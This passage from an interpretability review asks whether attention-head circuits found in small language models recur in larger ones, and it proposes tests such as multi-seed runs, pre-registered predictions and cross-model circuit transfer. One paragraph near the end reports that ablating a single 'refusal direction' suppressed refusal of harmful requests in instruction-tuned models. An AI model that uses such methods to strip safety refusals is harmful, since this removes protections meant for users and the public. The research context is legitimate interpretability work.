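In Llama and Gemma, the difference between true and false comparisons is visible before the strongest head acts. It appears by layer 13 in Llama and begins to appear around layer 18 in Gemma. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the strongest heads in these models amplify an existing signal, and that the computation is spread over more components than in Qwen.

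The evidence for this contrast is stronger for Gemma than for Llama. Llama's strongest head has 2.6 times the effect of its second strongest, while the ratio in Qwen2.5-7B is 1.7. The test for an earlier signal checks only the two directions along which the residual stream varies most, so it could miss a signal in another direction in Qwen before layer 24. Bhardia and colleagues did not run path patching on Llama or Gemma, so the connections in those models remain unknown.

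They also chose a different task from Hanna and colleagues' year-completion prompts because they wanted a circuit that gives a true-or-false answer. Their results therefore do not show whether GPT-2's greater-than circuit also appears in these larger models.

### Attention heads that share keys and values

GPT-2 and Pythia use standard multi-head attention, where every head computes its own queries, keys and values. Newer models often use grouped-query attention, where several heads share one set of keys and values to save memory during text generation. Each head still has its own queries, so heads in the same group can attend to different tokens.

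If a layer has h query heads and n sets of keys and values, each set serves r = h/n heads. The output of head i is

softmax(QᵢK_gᵀ/√d) V_g, with g = ⌊i/r⌋

where d is the length of each query vector. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 query heads and four sets per layer, so heads 0 to 6 share one set, heads 7 to 13 share the next, and so on.

In the preprint *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) argues that sharing makes circuits more concentrated. ICML, a peer-reviewed machine-learning conference, also lists the paper on its 2026 site, possibly as a workshop paper. Venkatesh removed heads from three Pythia and three Qwen2.5 models in order of importance until each had lost 80% of its performance on a task.

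| Model | Removals needed, IOI | Layer of strongest IOI head | Removals needed, induction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M (12 layers) | 5 | 8 | More than 20 |
| Pythia-1.4B (24 layers) | 2 | 12 | 22 |
| Pythia-6.9B (32 layers) | 3 | 16 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B (24 layers) | 1 | 23 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (28 layers) | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) | 1 | 0 | 6 |

Venkatesh concludes that attention design predicts a circuit's concentration better than model size does. Most frontier models use some form of key-value sharing, so they could be easier to analyse than researchers assume.

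However, the removals may not be comparable. Venkatesh explains the result by noting that removing one shared set of keys and values disrupts every head that uses it, which in these Qwen models means six or seven heads. If every disrupted head is counted, the Qwen models lose at least as many heads on IOI as the Pythia models do, and the difference on induction shrinks.

The location of the strongest heads is another problem. In the two larger Qwen models, removing a single head in layer 0 badly damages IOI, and layer 0 is also the bottleneck for recalling facts. A component that both tasks need so early may do basic processing for any text. Venkatesh found that removing a random head from the middle layers did no damage, but a fairer control would remove other heads in layer 0.

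The models also gave the right name only a slightly higher logit than the wrong one in this test. The difference was between 0.29 and 0.55 in Pythia, compared with 4.00 for Pythia 1B in Xu's experiment. Venkatesh also reports no working induction heads in Pythia-160M, where Tigges and colleagues found several. The prompts or the scoring may therefore not accurately measure what these models can do.

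For fact recall in Qwen2.5, Venkatesh reports a sudden change between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, after which one removal is enough to break the circuit. But for the 0.5B model, the paper gives eight removals in the text and one in its table. If the table is right, the number of removals needed doesn't change with size, although the location of the strongest head still does.

Even if Qwen's circuits are more concentrated, grouped-query attention may not be the reason. Venkatesh acknowledges that Qwen2.5 and Pythia also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, and that isolating the cause would require matched models trained with and without grouped-query attention. Grouped-query attention is also not enough to concentrate every circuit, because Llama 3 and Gemma 2 both use it, yet Bhardia and colleagues found no dominant head for number comparison in Gemma.

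Removing a similarly small number of heads breaks IOI in all three Qwen2.5 models, but the head whose removal does the most damage is in the last layer of the smallest model and in the first layer of the other two. Even within one family, a similar level of concentration does not mean a similar circuit.

Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, has no attention heads, but Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards Universality* that many of its features resemble a transformer's and that its induction circuit has an analogous structure. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a Mamba model with 370 million parameters that solves IOI by shifting information about the names one position forward and performing the key operations in layer 39. Mamba cannot share head roles with GPT-2, so any similarity between them would have to be in their features or algorithm.

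### IOI circuits at 7 billion parameters

Rai and colleagues also searched for IOI circuits in models far larger than GPT-2 small. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit found on sentences with two people had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those sentences and 0.63 on sentences with three. A fairly small part of a 7-billion-parameter model can therefore do the original task, but that part does less well on the harder three-person version.

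These scores do not show what the heads in the circuit do. A faithful circuit in Qwen could use name movers and S-inhibition heads, or it could use a different method.

### Multiple-choice answers in Chinchilla

In the preprint *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested whether circuit analysis works on a much larger model, Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. They studied how Chinchilla outputs the right letter on multiple-choice questions once it has identified the correct answer.

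Standard methods such as activation patching still worked at this size and identified a small set of attention heads and MLPs that act on the output. Some of these heads attend to the letter of the right answer and raise its logit. They resemble the name movers in GPT-2, although copying a token from the prompt is a very general role.

Lieberum and colleagues then tried to explain how the heads recognise the right letter. The heads seem to rely partly on the letter's place in the list, such as third. But this did not fully explain their behaviour when the researchers replaced the usual letters with random ones. Venkatesh describes the evidence as mixed, because the techniques transferred to the larger model but the researchers only partly understood the components they found.

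The study shows that circuit methods can find important components in a model with 70 billion parameters. It provides little evidence on whether known circuits recur there, because it did not look for a circuit that researchers had already described in a small model.

### Attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic analysed Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight commercial model. Anthropic published the study on its own website rather than in a peer-reviewed journal.

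They used features instead of heads as the basic units. They trained a substitute for the model's MLPs that breaks their activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. An attribution graph then shows which features influence one another and the output on a single prompt.

One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Texas becoming active and then contributing to the answer, "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This supports their explanation that the model identifies the state as an intermediate step.

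Another case study somewhat resembles a result from smaller models. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, some features estimate the total while others compute its last digit. The successor head in Pythia-1.4B also reads features for a number's last digit. But nobody has shown that the two models' features match, and adding two numbers is a different task from continuing a sequence.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their method satisfactorily explained only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The substitute model also reproduces the original imperfectly, so each graph leaves some of the computation unexplained. Venkatesh cites this work as evidence that circuits in larger models are denser and harder to isolate.

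The study did not test IOI or greater-than, and its method would miss an important part of the IOI circuit. An attribution graph takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it can show what information a head moved but not why the head attended where it did. It could therefore show "Mary" reaching the output without showing how S-inhibition heads steered attention away from "John".

Outside researchers cannot run the missing tests themselves, because neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic has released the weights of these models.

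## How much agreement within one family proves, and which tests would prove more

Without access to the weights of frontier models, outside researchers have to extrapolate from smaller ones. The extrapolation usually starts from the recurrence of a circuit across the sizes of one family. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The same circuit appears in several sizes of the family.
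2. Each size is a separate test, because each started from its own random weights.
3. The circuit would probably not have recurred if universality were false.
4. What holds for these models and tasks also holds for others.

If all four premises were true, we could expect circuits found in small models to carry over to frontier models. But some have much better support than others.

### Does the same circuit appear at each size?

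The circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) is mostly the same across Pythia sizes, except that the 160M model lacks duplicate-token heads. In GPT-2, researchers have traced the circuit's connections in only two sizes, and the evidence for tasks other than IOI is less detailed.

The IOI circuit can differ between variants of the task, even within one model. In all three models they tested, Rai and colleagues found pairs of IOI variants whose circuits failed to transfer in either direction. Two model sizes could therefore share a circuit for the standard two-person sentences but use different circuits for sentences with three people.

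The premise holds only for a stated task and level of sameness. *What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of code models, similarly criticizes the wider literature for mostly treating universality as a single yes-or-no question, when the answer can differ from one aspect to another.

### Is each size a separate test?

The main strength of the argument is that two models of different widths have different numbers of weights, so they cannot start from the same ones. If the starting weights largely determined which circuit forms, models of different sizes should often have different circuits.

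Recurrence across sizes also shows some robustness to depth and width, which retraining a single size cannot show.

Trott compared how much model size and seed affect one simple component, previous-token attention. He tracked its strength throughout training and correlated the resulting curves between pairs of models. The average correlation was 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between different sizes, so changing the size made little more difference than changing the seed, at least to when this kind of attention develops.

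Having only one run per size is less of a problem when the sizes agree than when they disagree, because the same circuit would rarely appear repeatedly by chance. But four runs are too few to show that nearly every run would produce it.

### Would the circuit have recurred anyway?

The sizes of a family have separate starting weights but share almost everything else, and any of these shared ingredients could produce the same circuit:

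- The training data contain the same patterns in the same proportions, so the same heads are useful at every size.
- The tokenizer turns a given name into the same tokens at every size. If "Mary" is one token, every model can copy it in one step.
- The architecture gives every size the same kinds of components and the same way of encoding position.

However, shared data, tokenizer and architecture are only partly a rival explanation to universality. Strong universality is a claim about models trained in similar ways, and the sizes of one family fit that description. Finding the same circuit across a family therefore supports the claim if "similar" is read narrowly. The reading that matters for frontier models is broader and requires a circuit to survive new data, a new tokenizer and a modified architecture as well.

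Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that even small models can learn, which raises a different problem. If a transformer has only one efficient way to do IOI, the circuit would recur in every family. Universality would then be true for IOI, but this would tell us little about tasks with many good solutions. For example, small networks can learn group multiplication in several ways, and different networks often learn different ones.

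Testing more families addresses the third premise, but it cannot answer the objection about simple tasks, which applies to the fourth. Researchers would therefore need harder tasks as well as more families.

### A worked example

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a finding favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the finding if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. The probabilities in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

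Suppose researchers know a circuit from one model and look for it in others. Three hypotheses give different chances of finding it:

| Hypothesis | Chance in another size of the family | Chance in another family |
|---|---|---|
| Universality: the circuit forms in nearly all models trained on similar tasks | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Shared causes: it depends on the family's data, tokenizer or architecture | 0.85 | 0.3 |
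| Arbitrary solutions: it depends on chance in each training run | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Finding the circuit in one more size favours universality over arbitrary solutions by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5 to 1. But it favours universality over shared causes by only 0.9/0.85, or 1.06 to 1. If we treat the sizes as independent, five of them give

(0.9/0.85)⁵ ≈ 1.33

so the evidence is still only 1.33 to 1. One success in another family gives 0.9/0.3, or 3 to 1. It would take about 20 sizes of one family to provide as much evidence.

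The next table shows the probability of each hypothesis if we start by considering all three equally likely.

| Evidence | Universality | Shared causes | Arbitrary solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Circuit found in one size | 46% | 44% | 10% |
| Circuit found in five sizes | 57% | 43% | Below 0.1% |
| Found in five sizes and another family | 80% | 20% | Below 0.1% |
| Found in five sizes but not in another family | 16% | 84% | Below 0.1% |

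Finding the same circuits across one family almost rules out arbitrary solutions, but it barely helps distinguish universality from shared causes. Testing another family would help distinguish them whether or not the circuits recur. Not finding them there would favour shared causes over universality by 0.7/0.1, or 7 to 1.

The result depends heavily on the figure of 0.85. If shared causes would produce the circuit in only 60% of sizes, finding it in five sizes would give a ratio of 7.6 to 1 instead of 1.33 to 1. Anyone defending the argument from recurrence would have to show that shared data, tokenizer and architecture are often not enough to produce the same circuit.

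Researchers already have some evidence from other families. The IOI circuits of GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M share most of their roles, and successor heads appear in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2. Because the IOI match is only partial, it should count for less than the full 3 to 1.

### Why five sizes may count as little more than one

The figure of 1.33 is probably too high, because the sizes are not independent if something they share affects them all. For example, if the Pile lacked the patterns needed to learn a circuit, no size of Pythia would develop that circuit.

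Statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size. If n measurements all have the same correlation ρ with one another, their average is as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent measurements. With a correlation of 0.8, another illustrative figure, five sizes count as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 1.2. However many sizes we add, the total can never exceed 1/0.8, or 1.25. One model from each of five unrelated families would count as five.

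As a rough adjustment, we can replace five with 1.2 in the worked example, which reduces the evidence for universality over shared causes from 1.33:1 to 1.07:1. The evidence against arbitrary solutions does not shrink in this way, because the sizes would be independent if chance in each run determined the circuit.

Evolutionary biologists have faced a similar problem. Felsenstein (1985) pointed out in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method* that related species are not independent data points because they inherit traits from common ancestors. Eight species that form four pairs of close relatives provide nearly four independent points, and 40 species in two groups provide closer to three than to 40. Picking species at random does not help if most of the available ones belong to the same few groups.

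Felsenstein's solution was to analyse differences between relatives. The difference between two sister species depends only on what happened after they split, so it is independent of the difference between two sisters elsewhere in the tree. To find out whether larger models tend to add duplicate-token heads, interpretability researchers could similarly compare a small and a large model within each of several families and count each family once.

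The analogy to species with a common ancestor is limited because OpenAI's and EleutherAI's models do not inherit weights from smaller ones. They are more like species that share an environment. Felsenstein noted that ancestry stops mattering if traits adapt to the environment almost immediately, but that two traits may then be correlated only because both respond to the same environmental factor. For the Pythia models, that factor could be the Pile, their shared training data.

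Differences between distant relatives are hard to attribute to a single cause. Huey, Garland and Turelli (2019) illustrate this in *Revisiting a Key Innovation in Evolutionary Biology* with the muskrat, which dives, and the guinea pig, which doesn't. A difference between their hearts could be an adaptation to diving, or it could arise because guinea pigs are domesticated, live at high altitude or belong to a different branch of the rodents. Comparisons between Pythia and Qwen2.5 are similarly hard to interpret, because the two families differ in several ways at once.

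Researchers also cannot draw a random sample of models. Trott points out that developers mostly build models for particular research or commercial purposes, so the available models do not represent all the models someone could train.

### Tests that would provide better evidence

Six kinds of test would address the weak points in the argument. For each, the table shows which results would count for or against the claim that circuits transfer to frontier models, and who could run the test.

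| Test | Result in favour | Result against | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several seeds at each size | Nearly every run has the same roles and connections | Runs of one size use several different circuits | Universities for small models; large developers for the rest |
| Data, tokenizer and architecture varied separately | The circuit survives each change | It disappears when one ingredient changes | Universities for data and tokenizer; model developers for architecture |
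| Predictions registered in advance | Specific predictions from small models hold in the larger one | They fail, or do no better than a generic guess | Anyone, for open models; the developer or an auditor with access, for closed ones |
| Causal transfer | A small model's circuit identifies a working circuit in the larger one | It does no better than scrambled or wrong-task circuits | The same groups |
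| Tasks that small models cannot do | The larger model combines known parts in predictable ways | It relies on parts or connections with no known counterpart | Developers, and researchers with enough computing power for large open models |
| False-positive controls | The tests reject random heads and deliberately different mechanisms | The tests also "find" the circuit in these controls | Anyone who runs the other tests |

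### Several seeds at each size

Researchers could start this test with existing models, such as the repeated runs from *PolyPythias* and *DataDecide* (2025), which provides three runs at each of its sizes, up to 1 billion parameters. They would trace the IOI connections in each run, then compare the variation between seeds with the variation between sizes.

Researchers should decide beforehand which runs to exclude. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), which also uses the repeated Pythia runs, drops any run whose loss on recent text is more than 0.01 nats per byte above the median. Without such a rule, researchers could mistake a badly trained run for evidence against universality, or be tempted to discard a good run because it lacks the circuit.

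Finding the circuit in ten out of ten training runs would show with 95% confidence that at least 74% of runs at that size develop it. Showing that at least 95% of runs do so would take 59 out of 59. Training that many small models is feasible, but training that many frontier models would cost far too much.

For large models, researchers would have to extrapolate from how similarity between runs with different seeds changes with model size. If runs become more similar as models grow, a single run of a frontier model would be more representative of others. Trott found a hint of this in previous-token attention, which developed more similarly in pairs of larger models. He notes that this may fit the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which proposes that larger models trained on more data represent the world in increasingly similar ways. But his largest model has only 410 million parameters,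 so the trend may not extend to frontier models.

### Changing one ingredient at a time

*DataDecide* is well suited to testing how training data affects circuits. Its developers trained models on 25 text collections, in 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, to learn how well small models predict which data will work best for larger ones. Circuit researchers could reuse these models. If circuits from models trained on two different collections differ no more than circuits from two seeds trained on the same collection, the choice between those collections probably doesn't affect the circuits.

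*TokSuite* (2025) offers 14 models that differ in tokenizer but share the same architecture, training data and initialization. A difference between two models' circuits is therefore unlikely to come from the starting weights, but agreement could be specific to that one initialization.

The models also differ in size, from 1.3 to 2.3 billion parameters, because their vocabularies differ in size (*No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance*, 2026). An IOI test should first use names that are a single token in all 14 models, then names that some tokenizers split, because a model that has to copy a name in several pieces may need additional heads.

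Architecture is the hardest factor to isolate. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a language model that mixes attention with recurrent layers, which could in principle show whether a circuit depends on attention. But the paper warns that the outside models it compares were trained on different data and for different lengths of time, which makes them less useful for judging architecture. A clean test needs two models from one developer that differ only in the feature being tested.

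If a circuit disappears after one of these changes, researchers will know which ingredient it depends on. Circuits from small models could still be useful for any frontier model that has this ingredient. For example, a circuit that needs ordinary attention but survives any change of data would be reasonable to look for in most transformers, but not in a purely recurrent model.

### Predicting a larger model's circuit in advance

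Registering predictions before examining a model keeps researchers from fitting its heads to familiar roles or adjusting thresholds afterward.

He and colleagues have shown that registration is practical. For their seven larger models, they searched for small candidate sets of heads and ran a pilot to estimate how well the sets worked. They then registered claims of the form "at most three heads are enough", along with the number of interventions they expected to need for each claim. The actual number fell within the predicted 80% range for 89% of the certified claims.

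The search and pilot used the same model as the final test, so the predictions are not evidence that anything transfers from a smaller model. To test transfer, researchers would have to derive every prediction from small models and register it before using the larger one.

Pythia-6.9B would be a good first target, since Tigges and colleagues left it out of their circuit search. From the smaller sizes, a researcher could predict that:

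- S-inhibition heads will account for more than half of the effect on the name movers;
- the heads that suppress the repeated name will not use the S-inhibition heads' output;
- the model will detect the repetition with both induction and duplicate-token heads.

These predictions are specific enough to be wrong. A prediction that some late heads copy names would be much weaker, because almost any language model probably has such heads. To measure how much the small models contribute to the predictions, a second team could register its own based only on general knowledge of transformers.

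Success in Pythia-6.9B would still show agreement only within one family. Researchers could then apply the same procedure to an open model from another developer, and finally to a frontier model, whose developer would have to run the interventions or give an auditor access.

### Carrying a circuit from a small model to a larger one

To carry a circuit from one size to another, researchers can learn a mapping between the two models. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*. They used models from the Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families and six tasks, including IOI, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Their method has four steps:

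1. Score how important each attention head and MLP in the smaller model is for a task. These scores form a list s.
2. Multiply s by a matrix W to get a predicted score for each component of the larger model.
3. Convert each predicted score into a number m between 0 and 1. Run the larger model with each component's activation set to m × (its normal activation) + (1 − m) × (its activation on an altered prompt).
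4. Adjust W until the larger model's output is close to normal, with a penalty for keeping too many components.

The researchers then rank the larger model's components by predicted score and measure faithfulness as they keep more and more of them. The area under the resulting curve is the circuit's overall score.

The table shows the results for multiple-choice questions. Shao and colleagues calculated the recovered share by dividing the transferred circuit's score by the score of a circuit found directly in the larger model. But an untrained mapping already scores at least 0.25, so the last column subtracts this baseline from both scores before dividing.

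| Source and target | Untrained mapping | Transferred circuit | Circuit found directly | Share recovered | Share above baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 103% | 105% |
| Llama-3, 1B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| Llama-3, 3B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 45% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 28% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 33% | 14% |
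| Qwen2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 29% | 6% |

Transfer from the 1B to the 3B Llama model looks complete, but the circuit found directly in the 3B model is a weak standard of comparison because it scores less than half as high as the one found directly in the 8B model. In Qwen2.5, very little transfers once we subtract the baseline. The transferred scores are also the best from several training settings, so they somewhat overstate how well the circuits transfer.

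IOI provides almost no evidence in this experiment. For Llama-3 1B to 3B, the directly found circuit scores 0.28, barely above the 0.25 for an untrained mapping, and the best transferred circuit scores 0.35.

The controls suggest the mapping uses information from the smaller model. When Shao and colleagues shuffled the source scores, the subtraction score fell from 0.49 to 0.25, the same as with an untrained mapping. On the easier set of science questions, the score fell only from 0.47 to 0.40, so most of it does not depend on knowing which source components matter.

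None of the four controls tests the mapping with a source circuit from a different task. Li and Subramani found that circuits for unrelated tasks share many components, so the mapping might mostly transfer these general-purpose components. If the source circuit for addition identified the larger model's IOI circuit as well as the IOI source circuit does, there would be no evidence that the IOI circuit itself had transferred.

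The method also requires examining the larger model before predicting its circuit, because the researchers train W by intervening on that model. This is true even in the hardest setting, where they train W on five tasks and test it on the sixth. Transfer to a model not used in training would be much better evidence, but it would need a mapping that works across several pairs of models.

### Tasks that small models cannot do

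Frontier models matter largely because they can do tasks that smaller models cannot. For these tasks, smaller models have no circuit to compare, so researchers have to test whether the larger model combines familiar parts in a predictable way. Merullo and colleagues set a modest precedent when the role of inhibition heads in indirect object identification (IOI) helped them predict how an intervention would affect the Colored Objects task.

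Researchers also need to choose test questions carefully. Venkatesh applied the head-removal test to factual questions in the three Pythia models. On the facts each model knew, it took 135 removals at 160M, 36 at 1.4B and 4 at 6.9B to destroy 80% of its accuracy. On the facts all three models knew, it took 135, 50 and 93 removals. The circuits seem to become steadily more concentrated with size on the first set but not on the second. A study should therefore report results both for questions that models of every size can answer and for those that only the larger models can.

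Researchers can already study behaviours beyond simple text completion, such as refusing harmful requests. One study tested whether refusal depends on a single direction in the residual stream, meaning one pattern across the numbers in each vector. In five instruction-tuned models, removing such a direction reduced the refusal rate for harmful requests from 65–91% to at most 1.4%. Adding one made the models refuse at least 94.5% of harmless requests.

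Finding the direction in each model shows that a general principle recurs, but it doesn't show that the same circuit produces the direction each time. To test for a shared circuit, researchers could trace what writes the direction in one model, register predictions about a larger one, and check them there. Venkatesh notes that it is still unknown whether his findings apply to circuits for deception or goal-directed reasoning, which would be harder tests.

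### Controls for false positives

A test that would find the known circuit in any model, even one that lacks it, provides no evidence that the circuit recurs. The simplest control is to disable randomly chosen heads, matching the circuit's heads in number and layer. Zhang and colleagues used a similar control in Pythia-160M, where random components did at least as well as the supposedly universal heads on gender tasks.

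A control that disables only one random selection of heads can mislead. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) repeated this control with eight more random selections in each of several models with about 1 billion parameters. In Pythia 1B, the effect of disabling random heads depended mainly on which heads the researchers picked. The paper recommends using at least five selections whenever the effect is large or goes in an unexpected direction.

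Random heads are a weak control, since a test could distinguish name movers from random heads and still confuse two different algorithms. Researchers should therefore also compute the IOI step scores on a model that does the task in a different, known way. They could train a small transformer for this purpose, much as Bayat Makou and colleagues trained networks with separate copying and lookup rules. If the scores remained high, they would not be reliable evidence that two models share an algorithm.

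### What frontier models add

Most circuit studies use models that lack several features common in frontier models, such as mixture-of-experts layers. In these layers, altering the prompt can change which small networks are active as well as the information they receive. Path patching would then mix the two effects unless researchers held the selection of networks fixed. Researchers could develop methods for doing this at a manageable size on OLMoE, one of the models in Xu's experiments.

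Another difference is reinforcement learning, which developers use after the initial training on text to reward successful answers. It could strengthen an existing circuit or replace it. Shao and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning often strengthens existing mechanisms, but reinforcement learning on long tasks may have larger effects. Comparing a circuit before and after reinforcement learning would test this directly, and anyone could do so on an open model if the developer released both versions.

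Many frontier models also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so part of their computation passes through the text they generate. A circuit such as IOI explains the choice of a single token. Even if every small circuit carried over to these models, researchers would still need to explain how thousands of such choices combine.

*Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, describes three obstacles to finding circuits in models above 70 billion parameters. Components can combine across layers in more ways, models may pack more features into the same space, and each output may depend on more heads. The survey describes the reliability of automated circuit searches at this scale as an open question.

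A failed search in a frontier model could mean that the circuit is absent or that the method doesn't work there. To tell these apart, the developer could check whether the same method finds a mechanism known to be present, such as one trained into a copy of the model. If it does find that mechanism, failing to find the IOI circuit would be evidence against transfer.
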